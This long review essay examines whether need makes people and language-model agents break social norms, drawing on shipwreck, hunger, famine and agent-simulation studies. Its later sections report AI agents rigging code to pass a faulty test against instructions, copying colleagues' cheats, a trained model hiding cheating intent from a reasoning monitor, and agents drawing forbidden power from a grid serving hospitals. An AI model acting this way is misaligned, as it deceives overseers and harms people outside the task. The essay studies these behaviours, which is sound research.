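This holds whenever s is below about 78, so only a disgrace that spoiled more than three quarters of the value of his life would deter him. If an armed officer would kill him half the time, his chance of living after rushing for the boat drops to 45%, and a disgrace worth 56 is enough to deter him. A man who was certain to drown otherwise would still have nothing to lose by rushing. But during the first hour on the Titanic, many men may have doubted that the ship would sink, and to them the officer's gun would have seemed the greater danger.

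### Eighteen shipwrecks

*Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters* (Elinder and Erixson, 2012) covers 18 disasters between 1852 and 2011, with more than 15,000 people on board. It leaves the Titanic and the Lusitania out of its main analysis because most of its hypotheses came from those two ships. On the other 16 ships, 17.9% of women survived, compared with 34.6% of men. Crew members were 18.7 percentage points more likely to survive than passengers, although their duty is to get the passengers off. Only 9 of 16 captains went down with their ships. Children appear to have had the lowest survival rate, though their rates are known for only nine of the ships.

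Women had a clear survival advantage over men in two of the 18 disasters, the Titanic and HMS Birkenhead, which ran aground off South Africa in 1852. They had a clear disadvantage in 11, and there was no clear difference in the other five.

These results count against the idea that time is what matters. The Birkenhead sank quickly, and women still survived at a higher rate than men. In the main analysis, six ships sank quickly and ten slowly, and the survival gap between women and men was about the same in both groups. Because it takes longer to get more people off a ship, Elinder and Erixson set the limit for a quick sinking at 30 minutes for a ship of average size and adjusted it in proportion to the number on board. An earlier version, *Every man for himself*, used 30 minutes for every ship. The change moved one ship, the Northfleet, between groups, but they found no effect of speed with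 either limit.

The evidence on captains' orders is less clear. Five captains gave the order, including those of both ships on which women did better. When Elinder and Erixson tested all their hypotheses together, the order improved women's survival relative to men's by 9.6 percentage points. When they tested the order by itself, the improvement was only 1.9 points, which could easily have been chance. They prefer the first figure because it accounts for differences such as the ship's nationality, and they conclude that whether women get priority depends more on the captain's policy than on the men's moral feelings.

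That conclusion is too strong for the data. Excluding the Titanic and the Lusitania, the captain gave the order on only three ships. The analysis includes nearly 11,000 people, but an order applies to a whole ship, so the comparison is between three ships and 13. A captain may also be more likely to give the order when the evacuation is calm and he expects the men to obey. Women would then survive at higher rates on ships where the order was given, even if the order itself had no effect.

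Women did about 10 points worse on British ships than on others in the combined analysis, even after allowing for the captains' orders and despite British men's reputation for chivalry at sea. The gap between the sexes narrowed after the First World War. Elinder and Erixson suggest that women had become better able to save themselves, for example because more could swim and their clothes were less restrictive.

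### What survival rates say about behaviour

Elinder and Erixson sum up their findings as "every man for himself", but they had data only on who survived, not on how people behaved. They point out that men have an advantage in an evacuation even if nobody behaves badly, because strength and speed help people get through crowded corridors and up tilting stairs. If only 10% of women would have survived without help, a survival rate of 18% would mean that some men helped them. They therefore accept that a small disadvantage for women is ambiguous, but they treat a large one as evidence that men rarely followed the norm. However, nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the norm.

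A minority of the men can also produce the pattern. Suppose a ship has 300 men, 100 women and 100 seats in its boats. If 100 of the men rush the boats and fill them, a third of the men survive and all the women die. The survival rates would make it look as if the norm had collapsed, even though two thirds of the men followed it by standing back, and died. Some of the men who rushed might also have stood back if they had expected the others to, as in Bicchieri's account of conditional compliance.

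The crew's survival advantage also has innocent explanations. Crew members know the ship, often have emergency training and hear early how serious the damage is, and some of them are needed to row the lifeboats.

The sample probably overrepresents British and American ships. Elinder and Erixson started from an almanac's list of 152 notable shipwrecks and kept those with usable records of which men and women had survived. Such records are scarce for ships from many developing countries, including the Philippine ferry Doña Paz, whose sinking killed more than 4,000 people by some estimates.

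Other emergencies leave more room for helping. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*, a review of how crowds behave, describes a deadly crush at a concert by The Who, where men tried to help women more often than the other way round. In a fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club, people gave more help to the elderly and infirm than to the able-bodied. In both cases, people seem to have kept following their everyday norms. Pulling someone to her feet in a crowd is dangerous, but unlike giving away the last seat in a lifeboat, it doesn't take away the helper's own chance of escape.

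Research on the aftermath of disasters supports the same conclusion. *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* cites research showing that helpful behaviour was by far the main response after Hurricane Katrina struck the United States in 2005, although the media reported widespread antisocial behaviour. It also cites a meta-analysis of 16 papers in which people more affected by war behaved more generously in experimental games than people less affected. Most of these studies measured behaviour after the worst danger had passed, so they are better evidence of whether norms survive a disaster than of whether people follow them at its height.

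### Missing a meal

Mild hunger is easier to study than drowning. *Acute hunger does not always undermine prosociality* (Häusser, Stahlecker and colleagues, 2019) reports four studies with 795 people in Germany. In the first two, students ate nothing after ten in the evening and came to the laboratory the next day. The researchers then fed half of them chocolate pudding in the first study and grape juice, glucose and buns in the second.

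Hungry students cooperated about as much as those who had eaten. In the first study, they put €4.52 of their €8 into a common pot, compared with €3.74 for the others. In the second, they put in €5.73 of €10, compared with €6.04. Neither difference was statistically significant.

In the fourth study, 363 people took part outside a university cafeteria, either just before or just after lunch. Some played a dictator game with €6, and gave away €2.60 on average before lunch and €2.67 after it. Others divided ten packs of nuts between themselves and a stranger. The nuts are the better test because hunger should make food in particular more rewarding, but people gave away an average of 5.2 packs before lunch, slightly more than half, and 5.4 after it.

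Häusser and colleagues also pooled the results. Hunger reduced generosity by about a tenth of a standard deviation in tasks where a person's outcome did not depend on anyone else's choice. That would be about 14 cents in the dictator game. They found no reliable effect in games where the outcome did depend on other people's choices.

Most people would not have guessed this. The researchers told another 197 people how much participants had given after lunch and asked them to estimate what hungry participants had given. Their average guess was €1.96, and 79% believed that hunger makes people more selfish. This belief may be part of why readers so readily accepted Turnbull's account of a whole people made selfish by hunger.

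The model of hunger as a drive also predicts a null result from one missed breakfast. In the earlier example, the villager obeyed until he was 3.5 units below his set point. An experiment that took him from 1 unit below to 2 would find no change in his behaviour, even though he would steal at 8. Häusser and colleagues say that life-threatening hunger is beyond the scope of their paper. They also suggest that even severe hunger might not undermine generosity, but their data can't support this, because behaviour may stay the same over a range of mild hunger and change sharply beyond it.

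Cheating is a clearer case of breaking a norm than keeping the money in a dictator game, which is also a doubtful one. Häusser and colleagues cite an experiment in which hungry participants cheated more than others to get a pack of snacks, but not to get money. That fits the drive model well, since only the snacks would relieve their hunger at once.

The effect of hunger can also change direction as hunger increases. In *Objective Physiological Measurements but Not Subjective Reports Moderate the Effect of Hunger*, people who were very hungry or not hungry at all rejected more unfair offers than moderately hungry people did. People who reject an offer give up what they were offered, so the hungriest participants were more willing than the moderately hungry to accept a loss in response to unfairness.

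### Losing an income

Poverty lasts longer than the hunger from a missed breakfast, but poor and rich people differ in many ways besides what they have to eat. If poor districts have more theft, the cause may be poverty, weaker policing or a larger number of young men. A sudden loss of income unrelated to people's character helps separate these explanations.

In *Stealing to Survive?*, Bignon, Caroli and Galbiati (2017) studied such a loss in nineteenth-century France. Phylloxera, an insect that kills grapevines, spread through the country from the 1860s and ruined many winegrowers. It reached different departments, France's administrative districts, in different years, so the researchers could compare the change in crime when the insect arrived in a department with the change over the same period in places that still had healthy vines.

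Suppose thefts in one department rise from 100 a year to 130 after its vines die, while thefts in a department with healthy vines rise from 100 to 110. The method attributes 20 of the 30 additional thefts to the insect. Lasting differences between the departments do not affect this estimate, because the method compares each department with its own past. Changes that affected the whole country, such as a new law, do not affect it either. The estimate would still be misleading if something else that raises theft, such as a local decline in policing, arrived at the same time as the insect.

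Bignon and colleagues found that the crisis increased property crime and reduced violent crime. The rise in theft is good evidence that losing income can lead people to steal. A general collapse of norms is an unlikely explanation, since violence would then have risen too. People seem to have broken the norm against theft because it kept them from getting what they needed.

The same result would follow with or without a desperation threshold. In Becker's account, a person steals when stealing pays better than honest work, and dead vines make honest work pay less. A winegrower who could still feed his family might therefore steal more after the crisis. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how close each thief was to destitution.

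### Looking for the threshold

Recent studies have looked for the threshold more directly. *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (2025), by De Courson and colleagues, reports evidence from the UK and France for the model's prediction that poverty makes people on one side of the threshold avoid risks and people on the other side take them.

This supports the model's account of risk, but a person can take a risk without breaking a norm, for instance by starting a business or buying a lottery ticket. An association between poverty and risk taking may also arise because failed gambles make some people poor.

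*Desperation and inequality increase stealing* tested theft directly, in experiments that used small groups of players as miniature societies. The size of the punishment seemed to matter more to desperate players than the model predicts, possibly because falling below a threshold in a game doesn't leave a player in real need, so further losses can still hurt.

Outside a game, the threshold is also hard to locate. *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?* quotes the political scientist James Scott, who described a level of subsistence crisis among Asian farmers, then suggested that "danger zone" might be a better term than "level". If the change is gradual, or comes at a different point for each family, population averages could hide it. The threshold may involve more than food, since people also fear falling so low that others stop respecting them.

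### Scarcity among herders and farmers

*Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior* (Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann, 2014) compares herders from two areas of Namibia that were alike in many respects but differed in how much grazing the land provided. In a game where players could destroy some of another player's money without gaining anything, herders from the area with poorer grazing did so more often.

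Destroying someone's money feeds nobody, so this can't be an override like the one in the village, where the thief's children get the grain. A likelier explanation is that the herders had learned from years of scarcity to value other people's losses. Where grass is short, every animal a neighbour grazes leaves less for a herder's own, so a neighbour's loss is often a gain. The herders might have brought that value into the game, as the players in *Habits of Virtue* seem to have carried cooperation from one game to the next. The comparison can't establish this, because it measured behaviour in both places only after the herders had lived with their conditions for a long time.

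Aksoy and Palma (2019), in *The effects of scarcity on cheating and in-group favoritism*, studied coffee farmers in Guatemala, who have little money in the months before the annual harvest and much more after it. The researchers gave them a chance to earn more by lying, once in each period. When the money was for themselves, the farmers cheated about as much before the harvest as after it.

The farmers lived in the same community under the same norms throughout, so this comparison comes closer than the Namibian one to separating the effect of need from that of long experience. But they had been through many lean seasons. They could save for the season, borrow against the harvest and count on the season ending, and none of them had to lie to survive it. Their honesty may depend on how poor they are over a lifetime, which doesn't change with the season.

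The two studies suggest that long scarcity can change how people treat each other even when a few lean months do not. But they measured different behaviour in different countries, so the contrast is only tentative evidence.

### The Ik during and after a famine

The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among the Ik of north-eastern Uganda between 1964 and 1967. In *The Mountain People* (1972), he described them as unfriendly, uncharitable and mean, and reported that they abandoned children. He concluded that scarcity had given them a culture of selfishness, which he thought so harmful that he wanted the authorities to round up the Ik and scatter them across Uganda in small groups.

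He had arrived shortly before a drought. The famine of 1965 and 1966 killed several of the children and elders he knew. Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020), in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*, asked whether he had seen Ik culture or people who were starving.

Townsend did fieldwork among the Ik between 2016 and 2018 and saw households share food, water, clothing and money every day. People told her that sharing is good, and often defined it as giving to someone in need. They also said that people usually share more in the dry season, when the fields produce nothing and the granaries run low. One man explained that someone who keeps his grain to himself will run out anyway, and then nobody will share with him.

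His reasoning shows how moderate hunger can strengthen a norm. If every family expects to need help at some point, a family that refuses to share today faces a sanction when it is least able to bear it. In the village, a man who relied on his neighbours for next month's food would have more reason to leave the store alone than one who didn't need them.

The researchers also had 120 Ik adults play a dictator game with 2,000 shillings, about a day's wage. In the plain version, players gave away 23% on average, and across all versions they most often gave nothing. The average in 17 earlier studies of other societies was 35%, and based on those studies, the next society's average would probably lie between 19% and 52%. The Ik fell within this range, so they are not unusually selfish by this measure. This is a weak test, though, because a fairly ungenerous people would also have passed it.

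Players who received two reminders of Ik culture gave more than players who received neither. One reminder was that the recipient was in need. For the other, the researchers asked players before the game about earth spirits that are said to bring trouble to people who don't share. Of the 60 players asked, 46 believed this. Neither reminder made a reliable difference by itself, perhaps because only 30 people played each version. Believers have a reason to share even in an anonymous game, because they can't escape a spirit's punishment by acting in secret.

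Townsend and colleagues conclude that famine caused the selfishness Turnbull described and that the Ik's norms had fully re-emerged within 50 years. The recovery may have been much faster. The linguist Bernd Heine worked among the Ik in early 1983, two years after another famine and a cholera epidemic, and at times felt he was dealing with a different people from the one in Turnbull's book. But Heine also found many errors in the book, so part of the apparent recovery may reflect those errors rather than a change in the Ik.

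The evidence counts against the idea that famine taught the Ik to be permanently selfish. The players in 2016 were 34 years old on average, so most were born after 1966 and must have learned to share from people who had lived through the famine or from those people's children. The older generation had evidently kept enough of the norm to pass it on. Turnbull also saw them repairing roofs at night, which suggests that they still knew the norm of repayment.

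It is less clear what happened to the norm during the famine. Some people may have had food but overridden the norm of sharing to feed their children. Others may have had nothing to share, or been too weak to walk to a neighbour's house even if they wanted to help. Townsend and colleagues favour this last explanation, following the anthropologist Robert Dirks, who compared behaviour in famines across many societies. People may also have stopped sharing because they no longer expected anyone to share with them. Turnbull could have seen the same lack of charity in each case, and nobody asked the Ik at the time what they still thought they owed each other.

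### How long the need lasts

Someone who has skipped breakfast has a small need that she knows lunch will soon meet, and breaking a norm would do little to meet it sooner. Even a slight dislike of cheating or fear of looking mean is enough to outweigh this need. The German experiments are therefore equally consistent with a learner who weighs norms against needs and one who never breaks a norm.

A man who is poor for years has time to learn whether his neighbours punish theft and which of his friends prosper by it, and to pass this on to his children. If he steals more than a rich man, he may be overriding a norm against theft each time, or he may have come to expect little from keeping it. Long poverty also lets him cope in other ways, such as borrowing, moving away or joining others in sharing what they have, as the Ik do in the dry season. Need can therefore lead to new norms of helping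 as well as to theft.

Passengers on a sinking ship have no time to learn by trial and error. Each has to act on what he learned before boarding or on an officer's orders, and he can't correct a mistake. Like the villager in his first famine, he has no stored value for this choice, and he may apply one he learned somewhere less dangerous, such as when holding a door. Most sanctions for taking a lifeboat seat come later, and only if he survives. This may be why orders and guns could matter more at sea than gossip does in a village.

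Famine can combine features of all these cases, since it begins as ordinary hunger, lasts for months and may end with a choice about who eats today. A shipwreck can also leave people starving, as it did Dudley and Stephens, the sailors who went on trial for killing a cabin boy for food. A single curve relating need to norm breaking would leave out how long people had been in need, what else they could do about it, and whether they had faced it before.

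### What people had learned before the emergency

An agent can override a norm only if it has learned it, and few of these records show that people had. Elinder and Erixson note that the idea of "women and children first" became widespread only after the Titanic sank, and seven of their 18 disasters happened before then. A man who took a lifeboat seat when the Danish ship Norge sank in 1904 may never have heard that he ought to give it up. If so, he violated a norm that later generations apply to him, but he did not override anything he had learned.

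The French crime figures have the same gap. They count offences, so they don't distinguish a winegrower who first stole when his vines died from an experienced thief who stole more often. Following the figures as incomes recovered would help, because overrides should stop then, while people who had learned that stealing was profitable might continue.

Better evidence would come from studying the same people before, during and after a period of need, and asking them each time what they approve of and what they expect others to do. Researchers could do this in Guatemala, where the lean months come at a known time of year, but famines and shipwrecks can't be predicted this way. Researchers can interview survivors afterwards, but survivors have reasons to describe their own conduct favorably, and on a ship without enough lifeboats, many of the men who followed the norm drowned and so can't be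 interviewed.

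## Language-model agents in simulated societies and shared work

Researchers can use language-model agents to study situations that would be too dangerous to stage with people, such as a lifeboat with too few seats. They can run the simulation as often as they like from the same starting point and record everything the agent reads, writes and does.

The agent in such a study is a language model connected to a set of tools. At each step, a program sends the model text describing the situation and listing the available actions. The model names an action in its reply, and the program carries it out.

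### Learning by training and learning in context

Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Developers first train the model to predict human writing, then use reinforcement learning, rewarding it for giving answers that people prefer or for solving problems. This reinforcement learning adjusts parameters that the model uses in every situation, rather than a separate value for each action. Changes made in training last and can affect any later conversation.

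In-context learning changes a model's behavior without changing its parameters. Text the model reads during a task, such as a record of what other agents did, affects how it acts only while that text remains in its context.

A language model retains what it learned in training but doesn't remember later events unless its context includes them. For many language-model agents, a program saves the agent's notes and adds them to later prompts. If the notes about an event are deleted, the agent no longer knows what happened.

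A language model can learn from text in its context without reward or repetition. One sentence forbidding theft can immediately change what the model does, just as new information changes what an agent that plans does. But a violation learned from context should stop when that text is removed, while one learned in training could occur in any context.

### Inferring a norm that nobody states

A model may obey a familiar norm only because its training data described it. To rule this out, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented 50 arbitrary norms in *NormGym*, like the taboo on harmless berries. A norm might forbid using one of two doors, require people to walk around a room in a certain direction or queue in a zigzag, or reserve some seats for one group.

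The model controls a newcomer in a small grid world, such as a café, with 5 to 9 other agents. The newcomer has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Breaking the world's norm is physically possible, but any agent that does so immediately gets a red cross that everyone can see. The newcomer spends 200 steps there and keeps a written guess about the norm. The researchers then freeze its last guess and test it with new starting positions and goals, where the shortest route always breaks the norm.

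A test counts as a joint success only if the newcomer finishes its errand without a violation. The table shows results for the layout where the newcomer learned the norm.

| Newcomer | How it learned the norm | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | In context | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | In context | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | In context | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | No need to infer it | 90.7% |
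| Two deep-learning programs | By training | 8.0% and 12.7% |
| Best human performance on each norm | From experience | 88.0% |

Claude Opus 5, the strongest model, completed 95.7% of its goals, so when it failed, it was usually because it broke the norm along the way. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so it had mostly failed because it hadn't worked out the norm, rather than because it knew the norm and put its goal first.

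The human figure overstates how well a typical person does, because the researchers reported the best result for each norm. Fifty people each attempted two of 25 norms, so about four people tried each one. If each person had a 40% chance of mastering a norm, at least one of the four would succeed 87% of the time. The figure is evidence that people can solve the tasks, but not that a typical person would do better than Claude.

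The deep-learning programs used DQN, the algorithm that learned to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, and trained from scratch on each norm for a million steps. Nearly all their success came on norms about where an agent may go, where they reached success rates of 33% and 44%. A learner can follow such a norm by assigning a low value to a place, but queuing depends on where everyone else is standing. In a new layout, their success on the norms about places fell to 8%, as one would expect if they had learned to avoid particular squares. Claude's overall success rate fell only from 55.3% to 51.3% in new layouts, because it could apply a rule stated in words to the new layout.

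One of the DQN programs completed every errand when it was not penalized for violations and collisions, but only about 11% when it was. The penalties may have taught it to avoid moving towards its goal at all, like the villager who stays away from the store during the distribution because he fears a sanction.

### Learning mainly from its own mistakes

The language models' guesses improved most after the newcomer received a red cross, less after another agent received one, and hardly at all after others behaved correctly. Human participants, by contrast, mostly said they had relied on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

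In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly guessed that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, the other agents broke this imaginary rule 173 times without a penalty. Every real violation in this world is penalized with a red cross, so a single unpunished breach was enough to disprove the guess. The model abandoned the guess only when it received a penalty itself.

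The agent's memory design may explain part of this. Its prompt contained the last 10 steps and a permanent list of the violations it had seen, so correct behaviour dropped out of the prompt after 10 steps while violations stayed. But about 30 of the contrary moves would have been in the prompt at any moment, and the list included other agents' violations as well as its own. People also learn less from restraint. Hertz's players learned less when someone passed up the chance to zap, but they did learn from the zaps they saw.

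Li and colleagues also checked whether the models were just copying what most agents did. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model never named this habit as the norm, and it still succeeded every time on six of the eight. It could therefore distinguish what everybody did from what the group punished, at least when a red cross marked the difference.

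The researchers then tried to teach the skill to a small model, training it on 33 of the norms and testing it on the other 17. Its joint success rose from 0.0% to 13.7% when it practised both choosing permitted moves and judging other agents' moves. But its guesses barely changed after it watched others, so it had probably become better at the task without learning to use other agents' behaviour as evidence. A larger model might respond differently to the same training.

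### Expecting too much punishment

Language models also start with expectations about who punishes violations. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) compared these with people's expectations. The models learned nothing during the test, so their answers reflect their training.

The researchers collected 450 short scenes in which somebody breaks an everyday norm, for example by taking credit for a colleague's work. They asked 871 American adults and six models how the violator and onlookers would feel, and what the onlookers would and should do. The onlookers were close friends and family, more distant acquaintances, or strangers.

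People expected much less punishment from onlookers who did not know the violator well. They predicted that onlookers would do nothing 22% of the time if close to the violator, 38% if acquaintances, and 60% if strangers. The models predicted too many sanctions and matched human answers worst for strangers. When asked what onlookers should do instead of what they would do, the models moved from gossip towards telling the violator off, while people still preferred restraint.

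The models also tended to leave out feelings that might lead an onlooker to help repair the harm. People thought close friends and relatives would often share some of the violator's shame or guilt, but the models mostly predicted anger, contempt or disgust.

An agent that planned with such expectations could comply more than its own interests required. Suppose a theft gains the agent 1 and a sanction takes away 4. If the neighbours punish one theft in five, the average penalty is 0.8 and stealing is worthwhile. An agent that thinks they punish half of all thefts expects an average penalty of 2 and leaves the grain alone. It may then never find out how tolerant they are. The experiment doesn't show that models behave this way, since the models were predicting other people's reactions and had nothing to gain from a violation.

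The study compared the models' predictions with human raters' predictions, not with what people really do, and Rai and colleagues think that people may themselves overestimate punishment. Participants in the experiment by Désilets and colleagues usually chose to do nothing about a violation. If the raters' expectations were already too harsh, the models were further from the truth than the comparison suggests. The researchers suggest that the models' predictions may be harsher because written text contains more outrage than everyday life does, or because later training favours firm moral judgements, but they could not separate these causes.

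### Copying a colleague's shortcut

In NormGym, the newcomer has to discover the norm. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, instead studied how agents behave when they have the norm in writing and then see a colleague break it. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so the agents learned only in context.

Each agent received a programming problem and tests to check its code. One test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly. An agent could act honestly by reporting the faulty test or submitting correct code that failed it, or cheat by making its code pass.

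Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. About four fifths of them used the same OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record but not the sentence.

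Once the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the cheat's influence, because the teams produced these records themselves, and the teams with only honest work may have had problems where cheating was harder or less tempting.

A later experiment avoids this difficulty because Vaid chose what each agent saw. Among gpt-5.6-luna agents, 44% cheated when the record held no accepted cheat, and 96% did when it held one. The share rose from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. The effect is still very large, but gpt-5.6-luna's starting rate was much higher than the 4% in the teams.

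### Permission or a method

Vaid interprets the accepted cheat as evidence of a group norm. The cheat shows what others do, and the word "accepted" suggests that the system approves. But a colleague's cheat also shows how to cheat, just as a man in the village who sees his neighbour leave with a sack learns that people steal and may also learn where they keep the key.

Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels to separate the effect of approval from the effect of seeing the method. When the record described the cheat as accepted, 96% copied it, and 68% still did when an extra line said that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat's author. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who were then shown those cheats also cheated. Approval therefore increased copying, but many agents copied the method despite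 evidence that the system disapproved. As in NormGym, agents learned less than they should have from seeing others punished.

An agent that treats acceptance as permission may be misreading the situation rather than overriding the rule, like the villager who sees people carrying sacks and concludes that the winter distribution has begun. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the acceptance as their reason for copying, although such reasoning doesn't always show what caused a model's behaviour. A note saying that the test was faulty reduced copying by gpt-4.1 from 86% to 44%, which suggests that some agents had misunderstood what the task required. The same note reduced copying by gpt-5.6-luna only from 95% to 81%.

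Honest colleagues could also make agents more or less likely to cheat. When six honest colleagues had submitted code that failed, 14% of agents cheated, although they had seen no one else do so. No agents cheated when the record was empty. The agents may have learned from the failures that honesty wouldn't work. But when an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, naming the faulty test and the rule, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 to 18 out of 84. The warning worked best before the system had accepted anything. Once it had, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning, compared with 20% when the record gave the cheat no label.

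Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, so learning in context does not always lead to copying. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and he cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The differences may depend on the version and the task as much as on the company.

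### How far the cheating carries

Vaid gave some agents a second problem with an empty record. When the second problem came in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect disappeared when only the notes carried over.

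He also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. He planted one cheater in each network and labelled nothing as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and other agents did so 2% of the time. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12% of agents were cheating by the end. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule. A violation can therefore spread quickly through a group without becoming a lasting habit, at least while the agents learn only in context.

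All of these results come from programming problems with one faulty test. Passing the test was also part of the agents' task, so they were not weighing a material gain against a sanction, as the villager does. Their behaviour most resembles that of a newcomer who sees violators prosper and copies them.

### When training rewards the shortcut

Vaid cites several studies in which models that learned to exploit flawed tests on some tasks then misbehaved on unrelated ones. In one, Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model learned during training to exploit flaws in real programming tasks and then also attempted sabotage, which nobody had rewarded.

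The wider misbehaviour depended on how the researchers described the exploit. When the training instructions presented it as acceptable, the model still learned to use it but did not misbehave elsewhere. This is hard to explain if the model only learned a value for each action, since the exploit earned the same reward under either description. The model may have learned something more general, such as that breaking rules is acceptable, only when using the exploit counted as breaking a rule.

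The paid norm-breakers in *The emergence of deviance* also broke other norms, apparently because they expected milder consequences. A model that generalises in this way may do so for a different reason.

Vaid's agents cheated more when a record suggested that cheating was acceptable, whereas the Anthropic model misbehaved less widely when its instructions allowed cheating. These results are compatible because permission encourages the permitted act but gives an agent that learns it less reason to conclude that it may ignore other rules.

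Punishing a model for cheating during training can also teach it to hide its intentions. Vaid describes work by Baker and colleagues (2025), who used a monitor to check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they included the monitor's judgement in the training reward and trained the model heavily, it kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention to do so. Similarly, a villager whose neighbours punish him for stealing may learn to steal only at night.

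### A forbidden source of power

Researchers have to make obedience dangerous for the agent to study overrides. Mohammadi and Yavari (*Survival at Any Cost?*, 2025) did this in 570 runs with 11 models. In each run, four copies of the same model try to survive for 13 turns. Each copy loses one unit of power per turn and is permanently removed if it runs out. The agents can draw from a shared battery or give power to each other. They can also take 10 units at a time from a forbidden grid that supplies homes and hospitals, and their instructions say that this directly harms people.

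The agents here learn only in context. The researchers tested three versions with different amounts of available power. In the scarcest, everyone could survive if each agent took 2.5 units from the battery. In the other two, the agents began with enough power to last to the end, so they didn't need to take any.

Scarcity increased violations in some models. The four copies of Qwen 2.5 72B used the forbidden grid 19.7 times per run when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce. They took power almost 20 times without needing it, so need can explain only the other 11 or so. Two visits each, eight in all, would have given them enough power for all 13 turns, even without the battery. If they had been overriding the norm out of need, they should have stopped once they had enough, but they kept using the grid.

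Five of the 11 models changed their behaviour significantly depending on how scarce power was. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the forbidden grid at any level of scarcity. Models that obeyed often died, with survival rates of about half or less, although they could all have lived without breaking the rule by sharing the battery fairly. Since the agents hardly ever gave each other power, the results may reflect poor cooperation as much as respect for the rule.

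The researchers also tried to imitate guilt by having the program add a sentence to an agent's prompt after a violation, saying that the agent felt guilty and had an impulse to make amends. When power was scarce, this reduced Qwen's violations from 31.3 to 6.9 per run. Putting the same moral and emotional directions in the prompt from the start reduced them only to 20.8, and some agents planned to commit violations and make amends afterward.

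Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that feedback after the act works far better than instructions beforehand, but their figures support this mainly for Qwen when power was scarce. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 8.2 violations with feedback and 8.5 with instructions. When power was plentiful, both models broke the rule less often with instructions. The effect of feedback also doesn't show that an agent has internalised a norm, because the program writes the sentence about guilt and the effect would presumably end if the program stopped adding it.

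### Starving beside a full larder

*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put a robot controlled by a language model in an isolated town with two human characters. Each had 15 units of food and could get more only from the others. The researchers ran each setting three times, and the robot again learned in context.

DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.3 violations per run, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo committed none, and the other two models averaged fewer than one. Nearly all of DeepSeek-R1's violations were spying, which could be as minor as watching another character for a chance to get extra food. None of the robots stole anything.

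These robots had enough food when they died. An agent needed three units a day to stay healthy, so 15 units would have lasted five days. The robot controlled by GPT-4o lived for two days on average and left 12 units uneaten. It failed to eat enough of the food it had, so its honesty is weak evidence about whether need overrides a norm.

In a further test, the robot had a real need for food. It had none, while its owner had 10 units and the other character had 100. The researchers collected ten plans for the first day from each model. DeepSeek-R1's plans contained 36 violations, 17 of them thefts, while GPT-o4-mini's contained two thefts and DeepSeek-V3's contained none. When a prompt told the models to behave ethically, the violations disappeared. This test is closer to the threshold example, where an agent with nothing can survive only by stealing. But the researchers recorded plans rather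 than actions, and the number of planned thefts varied between models even though the need was the same.

### Five simulated towns

Those simulations cover a few days of story time, or a week at most, whereas *Emergence World* ran for 15 real days. Emergence AI, which created it and published the results, builds AI agents and so has a commercial interest in how people think about agent safety. The agents in *Emergence World* live in a town with more than 40 locations, where they can talk, keep diaries, follow the news and vote on new rules. They lose energy over time and have to act to get more (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026).

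In *Emergence World*, Emergence AI created five towns with ten agents each. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. The rules in every town prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception. The table gives the results, with approximate crimes per day calculated from the totals.

| Model | Recorded crimes | Crimes per day | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | All ten agents survived |
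| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.3 | All died within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 46 | The town collapsed after about 4 days |
| Mixture of models | 352 | 23 | Seven agents died, and the total stopped rising |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 46 | Crimes were still rising at the end |

The Gemini and Grok towns had about the same daily crime rate. The Gemini town had almost four times as many crimes in total because it ran for longer.

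Emergence AI says it ran each set-up "several times" with similar overall patterns, but these figures come from one run of each. Agents in a town influence each other, so ten agents do not provide ten independent results. A single early quarrel could affect everyone in the town. The company says it is not making causal claims about the models.

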